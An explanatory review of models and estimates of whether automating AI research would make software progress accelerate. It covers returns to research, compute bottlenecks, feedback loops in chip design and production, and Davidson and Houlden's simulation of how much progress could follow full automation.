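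In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. The size of the effect is unknown, because researchers have barely studied how fast coordination tools improve. AI systems may also be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem to find when extra agents mostly duplicate work.

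### When compute can grow

Fixed compute is the strictest case. If compute instead grows at a steady rate, independently of the loop, progress still accelerates when r is above 1. When r is below 1, software growth settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute, rather than slowing towards zero. At that rate, the extra labour from better software and more compute exactly offsets the rising difficulty of research.

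With r = 0.7, that ratio is 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. If the compute for running AI researchers grew as fast, software with r = 0.7 would settle into doubling every three months. Its growth would be exponential but would not accelerate, as long as the chip stock kept growing at that rate and returns stayed the same.

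The loop could also make compute grow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that if machines can build more machines, even very weak returns to research produce acceleration. Suppose part of the machines' output goes into making more machines and the rest into research. If technology never improved, twice as many machines would build twice as many new ones, so growth would be exponential. Any improvement in technology also makes each machine more productive, which is enough to raise the growth rate.

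Suppose that doubling cumulative research makes each machine only 7% more productive, an exponent of 0.1. Machines and cumulative research double together, so each doubling raises the growth rate by 7%. If the first doubling of the machine stock takes a year, the doubling time falls to six months after ten doublings, and the stock reaches infinity after about fifteen years. With a fixed number of machines, the same returns would make technology grow only as the ninth root of time.

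Christiano suggests that weak returns to research might mean an explosion takes years rather than weeks, without changing the basic conclusion. But the argument requires machines that can reproduce everything they depend on, including mines, power stations and factories. If an essential input stays scarce, doubling the number of machines will not double output. Davidson and colleagues accept that scarce natural resources could have this effect, but note that innovation has so far more than made up for such shortages.

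### Adding the loops together

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops: AI improving software, AI designing better chips and AI producing more chips. The loops would probably start in that order and then run at the same time. Davidson and colleagues add up the loops' r values and compare the total with 1 to find out whether the combination accelerates.

The values for software and chip quality add because their effects on the workforce multiply. With compute no longer fixed, the amount of research labour is proportional to software level × chip quality × number of chips. If a doubling of cumulative effort doubles software level 0.7 times and chip quality 0.5 times, it doubles the workforce 1.2 times, so progress accelerates even though neither loop could accelerate it alone. Splitting the researchers between the two jobs in fixed proportions slows progress by a constant factor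 but leaves the exponents unchanged.

For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from evidence that calculating power per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of all inputs to hardware research. They reduce this number to 3 by assuming that human thinking accounts for 60% of those inputs, then double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI models. They then cut it to about 4 because researchers have already found the easier improvements. They think a further cut is justified because experts believe current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits, but they still expect r to be comfortably above 1. The doubling from 3 to 6 is the least secure step, since it depends on how much extra capability helps research.

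The argument about chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything that chip production needs, including more robots, then doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build. That gives an r of 1 before counting any improvement in the robots' design.

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. These are judgements about what is technically possible, leaving out regulation and other human obstacles. The loops are not independent, because all three would weaken if extra intelligence turned out to be of little help in research. A total above 1 also does not imply fast progress, because building factories takes years.

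### The condition for a network of technologies

The adding rule works when every kind of research draws on the same automated workforce. In practice, AI might do most software research but only some chip design, and each field might help others to a different degree. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for such networks of fields. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the combined feedback from technology and the economy outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

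Suppose AI does all the research in a network of two technologies, software and chip design, with λ = 1 and β = 1.5 in each field. Each then has an r of two-thirds. The table shows how a 1% improvement in either technology affects the pace of progress (the amount of improvement per year) in both.

| 1% improvement in | Pace of software progress | Pace of chip progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software | +0.5% | +1% |
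| Chips | +1% | +0.5% |

A technology's growth rate rises only if its pace of progress increases by a larger percentage than its level does. If software improves by 1% and chips stay the same, the pace of software progress rises by only 0.5%, so software's growth rate falls. If both improve by 1%, both paces rise by 1.5%, so both growth rates rise. This 1.5 is the largest eigenvalue of the table, treated as a matrix. In general, the largest eigenvalue is the percentage by which each technology's pace rises for every 1% it improves, once all are improving in their long-run proportions. As Cunningham and colleagues state the network condition, progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above 1.

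If a fixed number of human engineers design the chips instead, better chips still help software research, but better software no longer helps chip design. This breaks the loop between the two fields, and the largest eigenvalue falls to 0.5, the value for software alone. In an intermediate case, doubling AI labour multiplies the pace of chip research by only 1.4 (an exponent of 0.5), and the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1. The adding rule gives the same answer, since the r for chips falls from two-thirds to one-third, which brings the total to 1.

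The economy adds further feedback loops. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more research, chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can happen within a single company as its growing revenue buys more compute, and they think such effects are already under way. In one loop that doesn't involve software research, better AI earns money, the money buys compute for training, and the compute produces better AI.

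In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A little automation elsewhere can matter this much if software is already close to the threshold, because even a weak additional feedback loop may then take the total above 1. The researchers also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

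## Whether AI software has superlinear returns

Published central estimates of r for AI software and related programs run from about 0.8 to 4. Most are above 1, which would mean accelerating progress after full automation, but nearly all of their error ranges extend below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew very fast. If software progress depended heavily on that growth, r could be well below 1 when computing power stays fixed.

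### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so all the estimates are based on research done by people. The usual method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. Applying the result to automated research assumes that extra AI labour would advance software in the same way as extra human labour did.

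Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought includes a simple example calculation of r for algorithms in general, most of them unrelated to AI. On problems with large datasets, the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year over several decades. Between 1970 and 2014, US employment in programming rose about twelvefold and the number of computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold, so research effort probably grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

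Eth and Davidson put little trust in that number. Rates of improvement varied enormously around the median, with close to half of the algorithm families barely improving and about a quarter doubling in efficiency in under a year on average. The numbers of programming jobs and degrees are also poor measures of how many people were inventing algorithms.

Even with perfect data, the ratio equals r only if software grows at a steady rate. Suppose r is 1.2 and research staff has grown by 20% a year for a long time, so software grows by 24% a year. If staff growth then jumps to 100% a year, software growth takes time to catch up, and the ratio is 0.24 at first even though research hasn't become harder. If software growth is slowing down, the ratio is too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable approximation for the past, because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth,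 but they don't expect it to hold if AI moves progress off that trend.

### The 2024 estimates

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated r for five kinds of software.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Measure of progress | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.8 | Computing time saved | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 | Solving speed | Authors of papers |
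| Image recognition | 1.4 | Compute needed for training | Authors of papers |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Training data needed | Authors of papers |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | Solving speed | Authors of papers |

The chess data are by far the best, because Stockfish's developers estimate the gain from every change and record how many tests they run. The chess estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Each of the other four estimates rests on a single figure, the average growth of efficiency over several years. Epoch AI started from a wide range of possible values and used that figure to narrow it. One data point is too few to check whether the model fits. For image recognition, the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. None of the five estimates differs from 1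 by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI gave the most weight to the chess estimate, the only one below 1.

The threshold of 1 also doesn't strictly apply to every row. It concerns how much research labour a given stock of chips can supply, while the image-recognition figure measures the compute needed to train a model and the reinforcement-learning figure measures the data needed.

Estimates of the same quantity can also differ. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recogniser halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI estimated nine months for 2012 to 2022. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, using OpenAI's figure would reduce r from 1.4 to about 0.8.

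### The adjustments behind the later ranges

Eth and Davidson raise estimates like these for two reasons. Fine-tuning, scaffolding and methods that make models run faster all multiply the gains from better training, which could up to double r. Efficiency figures also miss most new capabilities, and counting those capabilities could plausibly double r again. Eth and Davidson therefore reach a range of about 1 to 4, which they then lower to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware grew throughout the historical period but would stay fixed in their scenario.

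These adjustments affect the result more than the measurements do. Applying the two increases and the final halving in full to the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 gives 2.8, while applying only the halving gives 0.7. Eth and Davidson argue for each adjustment, but the sizes are rough judgements.

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli lists computer vision as the basis for this estimate. Counting capability gains doubles r and allowing for experiments halves it, so the result stays close to the original image-recognition estimate.

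Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced newer estimates in 2025, again using the number of people publishing in each field. Their central estimates were 1.26 for computer vision (90% range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (90% range 1.07 to 3.21). Of their three ranges, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues point out that counting authors could bias these results in either direction. Language models use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision, so counting only language researchers leaves out some of the work. If the missing fields grew more slowly than language research, total effort also grew more slowly and the true r is higher, while faster growth in those fields would make it lower.

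Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across the three fields and calculate that, after full automation, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months if r stayed the same and no bottleneck appeared. But the calculation uses averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 means that each researcher achieves more when there are more of them, which is the opposite of what duplicated work would cause. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold increase would take about three years.

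### The compute objection

The estimates above attribute software progress to researchers, but those researchers also had more computing power every year. They need it for experiments, because many ideas for improving a model seem promising but fail when someone trains a model with them. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training of models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went into experiments. Full automation would supply a vast amount of new labour but no new chips, so estimates based on past progress could greatly overstate what labour can achieve alone.

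Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's growth after late 2022 to show how much this could matter. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on compute grew 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. If labour alone produced the efficiency gains, r is 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3.

Suppose instead that research input is proportional to compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3), a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents come from each input's share of research spending, assuming that a company buys both inputs until an extra dollar spent on either is equally useful. Research input then grew at a rate of 1.15, and r for labour and compute together is about 0.96. When only labour grows, research input grows a third as fast as labour, so the effective r is about 0.32. The same growth figures can therefore give values of r above or below the threshold, depending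 on how much of the progress is attributed to compute.

Under this assumption, doubling research input takes eight times as many researchers. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates fall by the same factor of three, to about 0.4 for computer vision and 0.6 for language models. Even the top of the language-model range, 3.21, falls to only 1.07. The factor doesn't apply to Eth and Davidson's 0.5 to 2 or to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, because both already include a reduction for compute.

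The two-thirds share is also uncertain, because it depends on current prices and on what companies believe about the value of experiments. It could change a great deal if research labour suddenly became abundant.

More compute may also have created opportunities to improve algorithms. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700 of the 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, leaving a factor of only 2.6 from changes that help equally at any scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps a lot in large training runs but rather little in small ones. Researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale, and those opportunities would run out if the scale stopped growing.

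Cunningham and colleagues offer another possible explanation. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale, but much less reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount of compute. Such methods might exist but have left little trace in the historical record.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

Cobb-Douglas is only one possible assumption about how easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies increase their compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

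Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive how progress after full automation, with compute fixed, depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that the usual threshold of r = 1 applies. If it is exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas reduction applies. If it is below 1, no amount of labour can raise research input beyond a certain limit, so progress cannot keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find. They consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, since human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

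An elasticity below 1 limits how much adding researchers alone can raise research input, but the size of that limit depends on the exact elasticity. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, their formula implies that infinitely many researchers would raise research input by only 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, but about 38-fold at 0.9. At 0.9, a lot of progress could happen before a shortage of experiments became the main constraint.

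To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model, in which the inputs to research are labour and raw compute, gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Their second, in which the inputs are labour and experiments close in size to the leading models, gives −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

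Both results come from the same 27 observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute could easily replace labour. But the leading models also grew, so the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute for them.

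The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not change the results, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance.

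Eth and Davidson give several reasons why fixed compute might not stop an explosion. Better software reduces the compute that experiments need, so if a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also focus on prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, which need less compute. Small experiments can help predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI showed when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

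The argument that experiments will need less compute works only if results from older or smaller models remain informative. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms improve the leading models as much as they improve the experiments, so a fixed stock of compute allows no more near-frontier experiments than before. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size would make the same compute go a thousand times further, but that is a one-off gain. Extrapolating from small runs removes the compute bottleneck only if AI researchers keep getting better at it. Chan and colleagues think this continued improvement is plausible, but describe the evidence on compute as mixed.

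### How strong the loop is now

Most of these estimates concern what would happen after full automation. The calibration that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026 tests the feedback loop as it works now, with people still doing part of the research. It multiplies three quantities, and progress can keep accelerating without more people or compute if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, which is r for all research inputs together
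- the gain in AI capabilities from more efficient software
- the gain in research effort from more capable AI

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on that scale, and they set the return to research at 1. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration only if 4.5 extra points at least double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

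The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point, which compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made software engineers faster. Engineers later told Anthropic that Claude made them about four times as productive.

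That fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It is self-reported, covers only engineering, and comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

An average over 16 points could also hide faster recent growth. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, recent growth would be about 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model had reported a twelvefold gain by October 2026. If that figure is comparable with the fourfold one, the rise between them would meet the threshold as long as it took no more than about seven points.

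The return to research is uncertain enough to reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. But they list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all the software in an AI system. At tenfold growth, the return would be 2.1 and the loop would need 7% per point, less than the observed 9%. At 1.5-fold growth, the loop would need over 40%.

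The estimate of how fast research effort is growing is also partly a guess. Staff and experimental compute have both grown about threefold a year, but companies do not publish what they spend on running AI systems for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so total effort may now be growing much faster than the rate used in the calibration.

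The figure of 4.5 points per doubling is better supported, since it comes from a long record of how capabilities rise with training compute. It relies on the assumption that a doubling of efficiency helps as much as a doubling of compute, which is false if many algorithms work only at larger scales.

The gain in research effort per point is the hardest of the three to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it indirectly. Earlier work on trading training compute for running compute implies that one extra point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running them gives the gain in total research effort. For that gain to reach 15%, the share would have to be at least half. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on the share but suspect it is still well below the shares for staff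 and experiments. It would rise as AI took over more of the work, so a loop that is too weak today could pass the threshold later.

### Separate estimates for efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's model requires returns above 1 for both efficiency (useful work per unit of compute) and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do). The October 2026 paper also estimates both.

The central estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. It comes from dividing an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by a staff growth rate of 0.86, measured at leading AI companies since late 2022. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Used alone, they would give very different answers:

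| Measure of efficiency | Weight | Growth per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1/2 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute for training language models | 1/6 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute for training image recognisers | 1/6 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Part of the training gain that does not depend on scale | 1/6 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

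The cost of running models most closely matches what the theory requires, because it determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. But the data cover a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025. The last row excludes every gain that depends on scale, which makes it the most cautious choice for a scenario with fixed compute. It is probably too pessimistic, since AI companies already train at very large scale and could keep finding methods that improve results at that scale.

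The estimate depends just as much on how research effort is measured. Adding experimental compute to staff raises the growth of effort to 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.8. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector, whose number grows by only about 23% a year, raises the returns to about 4.4. Part of this gap reflects the timing problem described earlier, because leading companies expanded very quickly after the release of ChatGPT and software growth may not have caught up.

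Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli also accounts for how much research work consists of long tasks. A curve fitted to METR's tasks suggests that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

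This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. The curve is based on little data about long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks with measured times take more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours, far less than a months-long research project. Fitting the curve to tasks over one hour instead would reduce the estimate to about 1.4.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the uncertainty ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, but the ranges reflect choices about how to weigh the published evidence, so 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the combinations. This result is more robust, and it makes efficiency the more likely obstacle.

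The model leaves out experimental compute, so its results do not address the compute objection. Like the simpler equation, it could also understate the effect of AI with better research judgement than any human.

### Data that would narrow the range

Faster progress on benchmarks would not be enough to show that returns are superlinear. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that more staff or compute can produce fast progress even when the feedback loop is weak. A loop that has just become self-sustaining may also look like ordinary growth at first. To tell a weak loop from a self-sustaining one, researchers would have to measure, over several generations of AI, how much each improvement raises later research productivity and how much harder further improvements become. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise proposes looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws",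 which would use early data to predict when self-improvement levels off.

The most useful number to know may be how fast leading models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In Tadepalli's model, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Companies could measure it on their own models, which outsiders cannot do reliably. If they also measured training efficiency at several scales, they would have a clearer picture of how much of the progress depends on growing compute.

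Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such reports. The figures would improve estimates of research effort but would not show what happens when labour grows and compute does not.

A company could measure the returns to research effort directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing how much they improve the software. Ho and Whitfill favour such trials, along with tests of whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones, and of how much "software" progress comes from better data. Only a few companies have enough compute to test methods at the scale of the leading models.

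Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of human teams to make the labour trials cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would bring most of the gain from doubling both, compute is a weak bottleneck. If it would bring only a small part, the estimates that credit all past progress to researchers are too high.

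## How much progress can come without acceleration

If r for AI software is 0.8, full automation will make progress much faster at first, and then progress will slow down. The amount of progress in the first year therefore depends on both the initial speed-up and r.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

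### The Davidson and Houlden model

The simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company with 1,000 researchers would have the labour of 900,000, far less than the 20 million in Chan and colleagues' estimate. Davidson and Houlden chose this definition of full automation as a compromise, because AI will pass through every level from a tenfold increase in research labour to a 100,000-fold one. The simulated explosion would start so slowly under a much weaker definition that omitting compute growth would distort it, while under a much stronger one, much of the explosion would be over before the simulation began.

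Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of recent AI progress and growing compute the other half. Once compute stops growing, software has to supply all the progress, so a year of AI progress at the old rate requires two years' worth of software progress. Fitting three years of AI progress into one year requires six years' worth of software progress in that year.

The simulation has four uncertain inputs:

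| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Exponent on labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the old rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The range for r starts from the computer-vision estimate and adjustments described earlier. The exponent on labour is λ times the share of progress that comes from thinking (0.6 × 0.5 at the median). Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the value of λ. For the ceiling, each year of AI progress means a tenfold rise in effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

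From these inputs, the simulation works out how long each doubling of software takes. Software doubled about every three months before full automation, so with a speed-up of 8 the first doubling takes 11 days. To get the length of each later doubling, multiply the length of the one before by

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p is the exponent on labour. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, which Davidson and Houlden choose so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

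With all four inputs at their medians, the second doubling takes 3.4% less time than the first. Once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, r has fallen to 1 and doublings start to take longer. The pace never rises more than about a third above its starting level. The first year contains between 3.2 and 4.4 years of AI progress, depending on how one converts the distance to the ceiling into software doublings. At a constant eightfold speed it would contain 4 years, so the initial speed-up accounts for almost all of the first year's progress in the median case.

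That result depends on r falling from the start. If r stayed at 1.2, the doubling times would add up to eleven months, and software would reach infinity within that time.

### The headline results

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They drew the distance to the ceiling uniformly from its range and the other three inputs log-uniformly, so the initial speed-up is as likely to be between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32.

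| AI progress at the old rate | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

To show how much can change in three years, Davidson and Houlden point out that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. This time, progress would start from AI that already matched human researchers.

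The initial speed-up could account for much of the one-year result, but not for the four-month one. At a constant pace, fitting three years of progress into one year requires a speed-up of 6, which about 60% of the draws reach. Fitting it into four months requires a speed-up of 18, which only about a fifth of the draws reach. Yet 41% of the runs fit three years of progress into four months, so progress must have accelerated in at least half of those runs.

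Davidson and Houlden also tried two more realistic versions. In one, companies have to train new models from scratch, and training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up. So each time the pace doubles, one doubling of software goes into halving the training time instead of making the AI more capable. Including retraining makes almost no difference to the results, because the pace rarely doubles many times.

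In the other version, the speed-up from AI builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once. The chance of three years of progress in one is 59%, about the same as before, but the chance of ten rises to 32%. The explosion is bigger because this version uses higher values for r and the distance to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden had lowered both in the main version to allow for the progress that weaker AI would already have made, but the gradual version simulates that progress directly. Davidson says that with the inputs left unchanged, a gradual build-up makes the explosion slower.

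### The speed-up needed for three years in one

A simpler calculation, with r constant and no ceiling, shows how the initial speed-up and r trade off. Three years of AI progress here counts as a 1,000-fold improvement. If software used to improve by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year, its old growth rate, g, was half the natural logarithm of 10, or about 1.15 a year.

Let s be the initial speed-up, so that software's growth rate just after full automation is s × g. By the growth equation from earlier, the growth rate is then proportional to A^q, where q = λ(1 − 1/r). The time that software takes to improve by a factor of M is

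t = (1 − M^(−q)) / (q × s × g)

Setting t to one year gives the speed-up required:

s = (1 − M^(−q)) / (q × g)

If r is 1, q is zero and the formula reduces to ln(M)/g. With M = 1,000, that is 6.9/1.15, or 6. If r is 1.2 and λ is 1, q is one-sixth, and the required speed-up falls to 3.6 because progress accelerates during the year. If r is 0.7, q is −0.43, and the required speed-up rises to 37 because progress loses most of its initial speed by the end of the year.

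The middle column of the next table repeats the calculation with λ replaced by 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's median for the exponent on labour. The last column also measures software in their unit, research labour. Software doubled every three months in that unit, so six years of progress is 24 doublings, or a factor of about 17 million.

| r | λ = 1, 1,000-fold improvement | Exponent 0.3, 1,000-fold improvement | Exponent 0.3, 24 doublings |
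|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 37 | 9.7 | 21 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

A lower exponent on labour again makes r matter less, while measuring progress in research labour makes it matter more, because the same three years then contain more doublings.

Three years of progress can therefore happen in one year without superlinear returns if the initial speed-up is large enough. With the settings in the last column, a speed-up of 8 is enough if r is at least 0.9. The minimum r falls to about 0.76 with a speed-up of 15 and about 0.64 with a speed-up of 32. One forum commenter has suggested 0.75 as a rough threshold for very fast software progress, which is close to the minimum for a speed-up of 15.

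Even when AI makes less than three years of progress in one year, progress can stay fast for a long time. With a speed-up of 8 and r at 0.7, the first year brings about 1.9 years of AI progress. Software progress slows throughout, but takes almost two and a half years to fall back to its old pace.

The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden gave a similar explanation of the 60% result in the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Finnveden noted that if r is 1, making three years of progress in one year requires an initial speed-up of 6. Three years of progress also includes enough doublings for r to make a large difference, so on this account r matters somewhat more than the initial speed-up. But when r is close to 1, an unusually high or low speed-up can decide the outcome. In Davidson and Houlden's ranges, the speed-up has a 60% chance of being above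 6 and r has a 58% chance of being above 1, so three years of progress in one is somewhat more likely than not. Davidson called this "a great analysis".

Finnveden also found that the ceiling reduces the chance of three years of progress in one year by only 5 to 10%. It matters much more for the ten-year result, because software may reach the ceiling before making ten years of progress.

### How large the initial speed-up could be

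Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of the initial speed-up.

| Method | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|
| Asking AI researchers for the total gain from abundant research labour | 10 |
| Asking them about each source of gain separately | 28 |
| Asking them how much less each person would achieve with less compute | 21 |
| Adding up specific gains, for an AI that codes better than any human | 5 |
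| Adding up specific gains, for an AI that does research better than any human | 417 |
| A simple growth model | 15 |

The figures of 5 and 417 come from the research behind *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario published in 2025. Davidson and Houlden consider the coder less capable than full automation requires and the researcher more capable, so the right figure should be somewhere in the wide range between the two.

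The growth model separates the number of researchers from how fast they think. Having 30 times as many researchers leads to duplicated work, so it raises the pace of research by a factor of only 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no extra duplication, but the researchers still have to wait for experiments, so it raises the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, the two changes increase labour 900-fold but make research only 15 times as fast. If all the extra labour came from additional copies working at human speed, research would be only about 8 times as fast.

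Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is an eightfold speed-up, below most of these estimates, because they expect weaker AI to have made many of the easier improvements before full automation. They measure the speed-up against the pace of progress between 2020 and 2024, so it includes anything that AI contributed before full automation. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025, which suggests that part of the speed-up may already have happened. If AI had already doubled the pace of software research before full automation, full automation would increase it only fourfold to reach the eightfold total.

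Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that full automation would probably speed up progress greatly even if r were too low for sustained acceleration. Part of the argument is that companies have never had an increase in labour comparable to making every researcher 30 times as fast. The leading companies have roughly tripled their staff each year, but good candidates become scarcer and new employees need training. Greenblatt guesses that tripling the staff is worth about as much as doubling it with equally good people, and that duplicated work reduces this to the equivalent of making the existing staff 1.3 times as fast.

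The same reasoning implies that growing compute caused most of the recent progress, as Greenblatt accepts. This supports the compute objection from the previous section, which applies to the initial speed-up as well as to r. If thinking accounts for a third of research input instead of half, the growth model's estimate of the speed-up falls from 15 to about 6. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the speed-up could be much smaller still.

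Davidson and Houlden sample the initial speed-up separately from the exponent on labour, although both depend on how much experiments limit research. If experiments are a severe bottleneck, the speed-up and the exponent would both be low, and r probably would be too. Separate sampling therefore understates how likely these low values are to occur together.

Greenblatt's own estimate of progress in the first year after full automation is lower than Davidson and Houlden's. Greenblatt measures the speed-up against the AI systems of eight months before full automation, not against human researchers working alone, because those systems would already have made research much faster. With that change and Greenblatt's other guesses, the model gives about 2.5 years of progress. Greenblatt also looked at the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by some of the *AI 2027* team. In a run that falls just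 short of sustained acceleration, it gives a little over two years of progress in the year after full automation, a figure Greenblatt suspects is too low.

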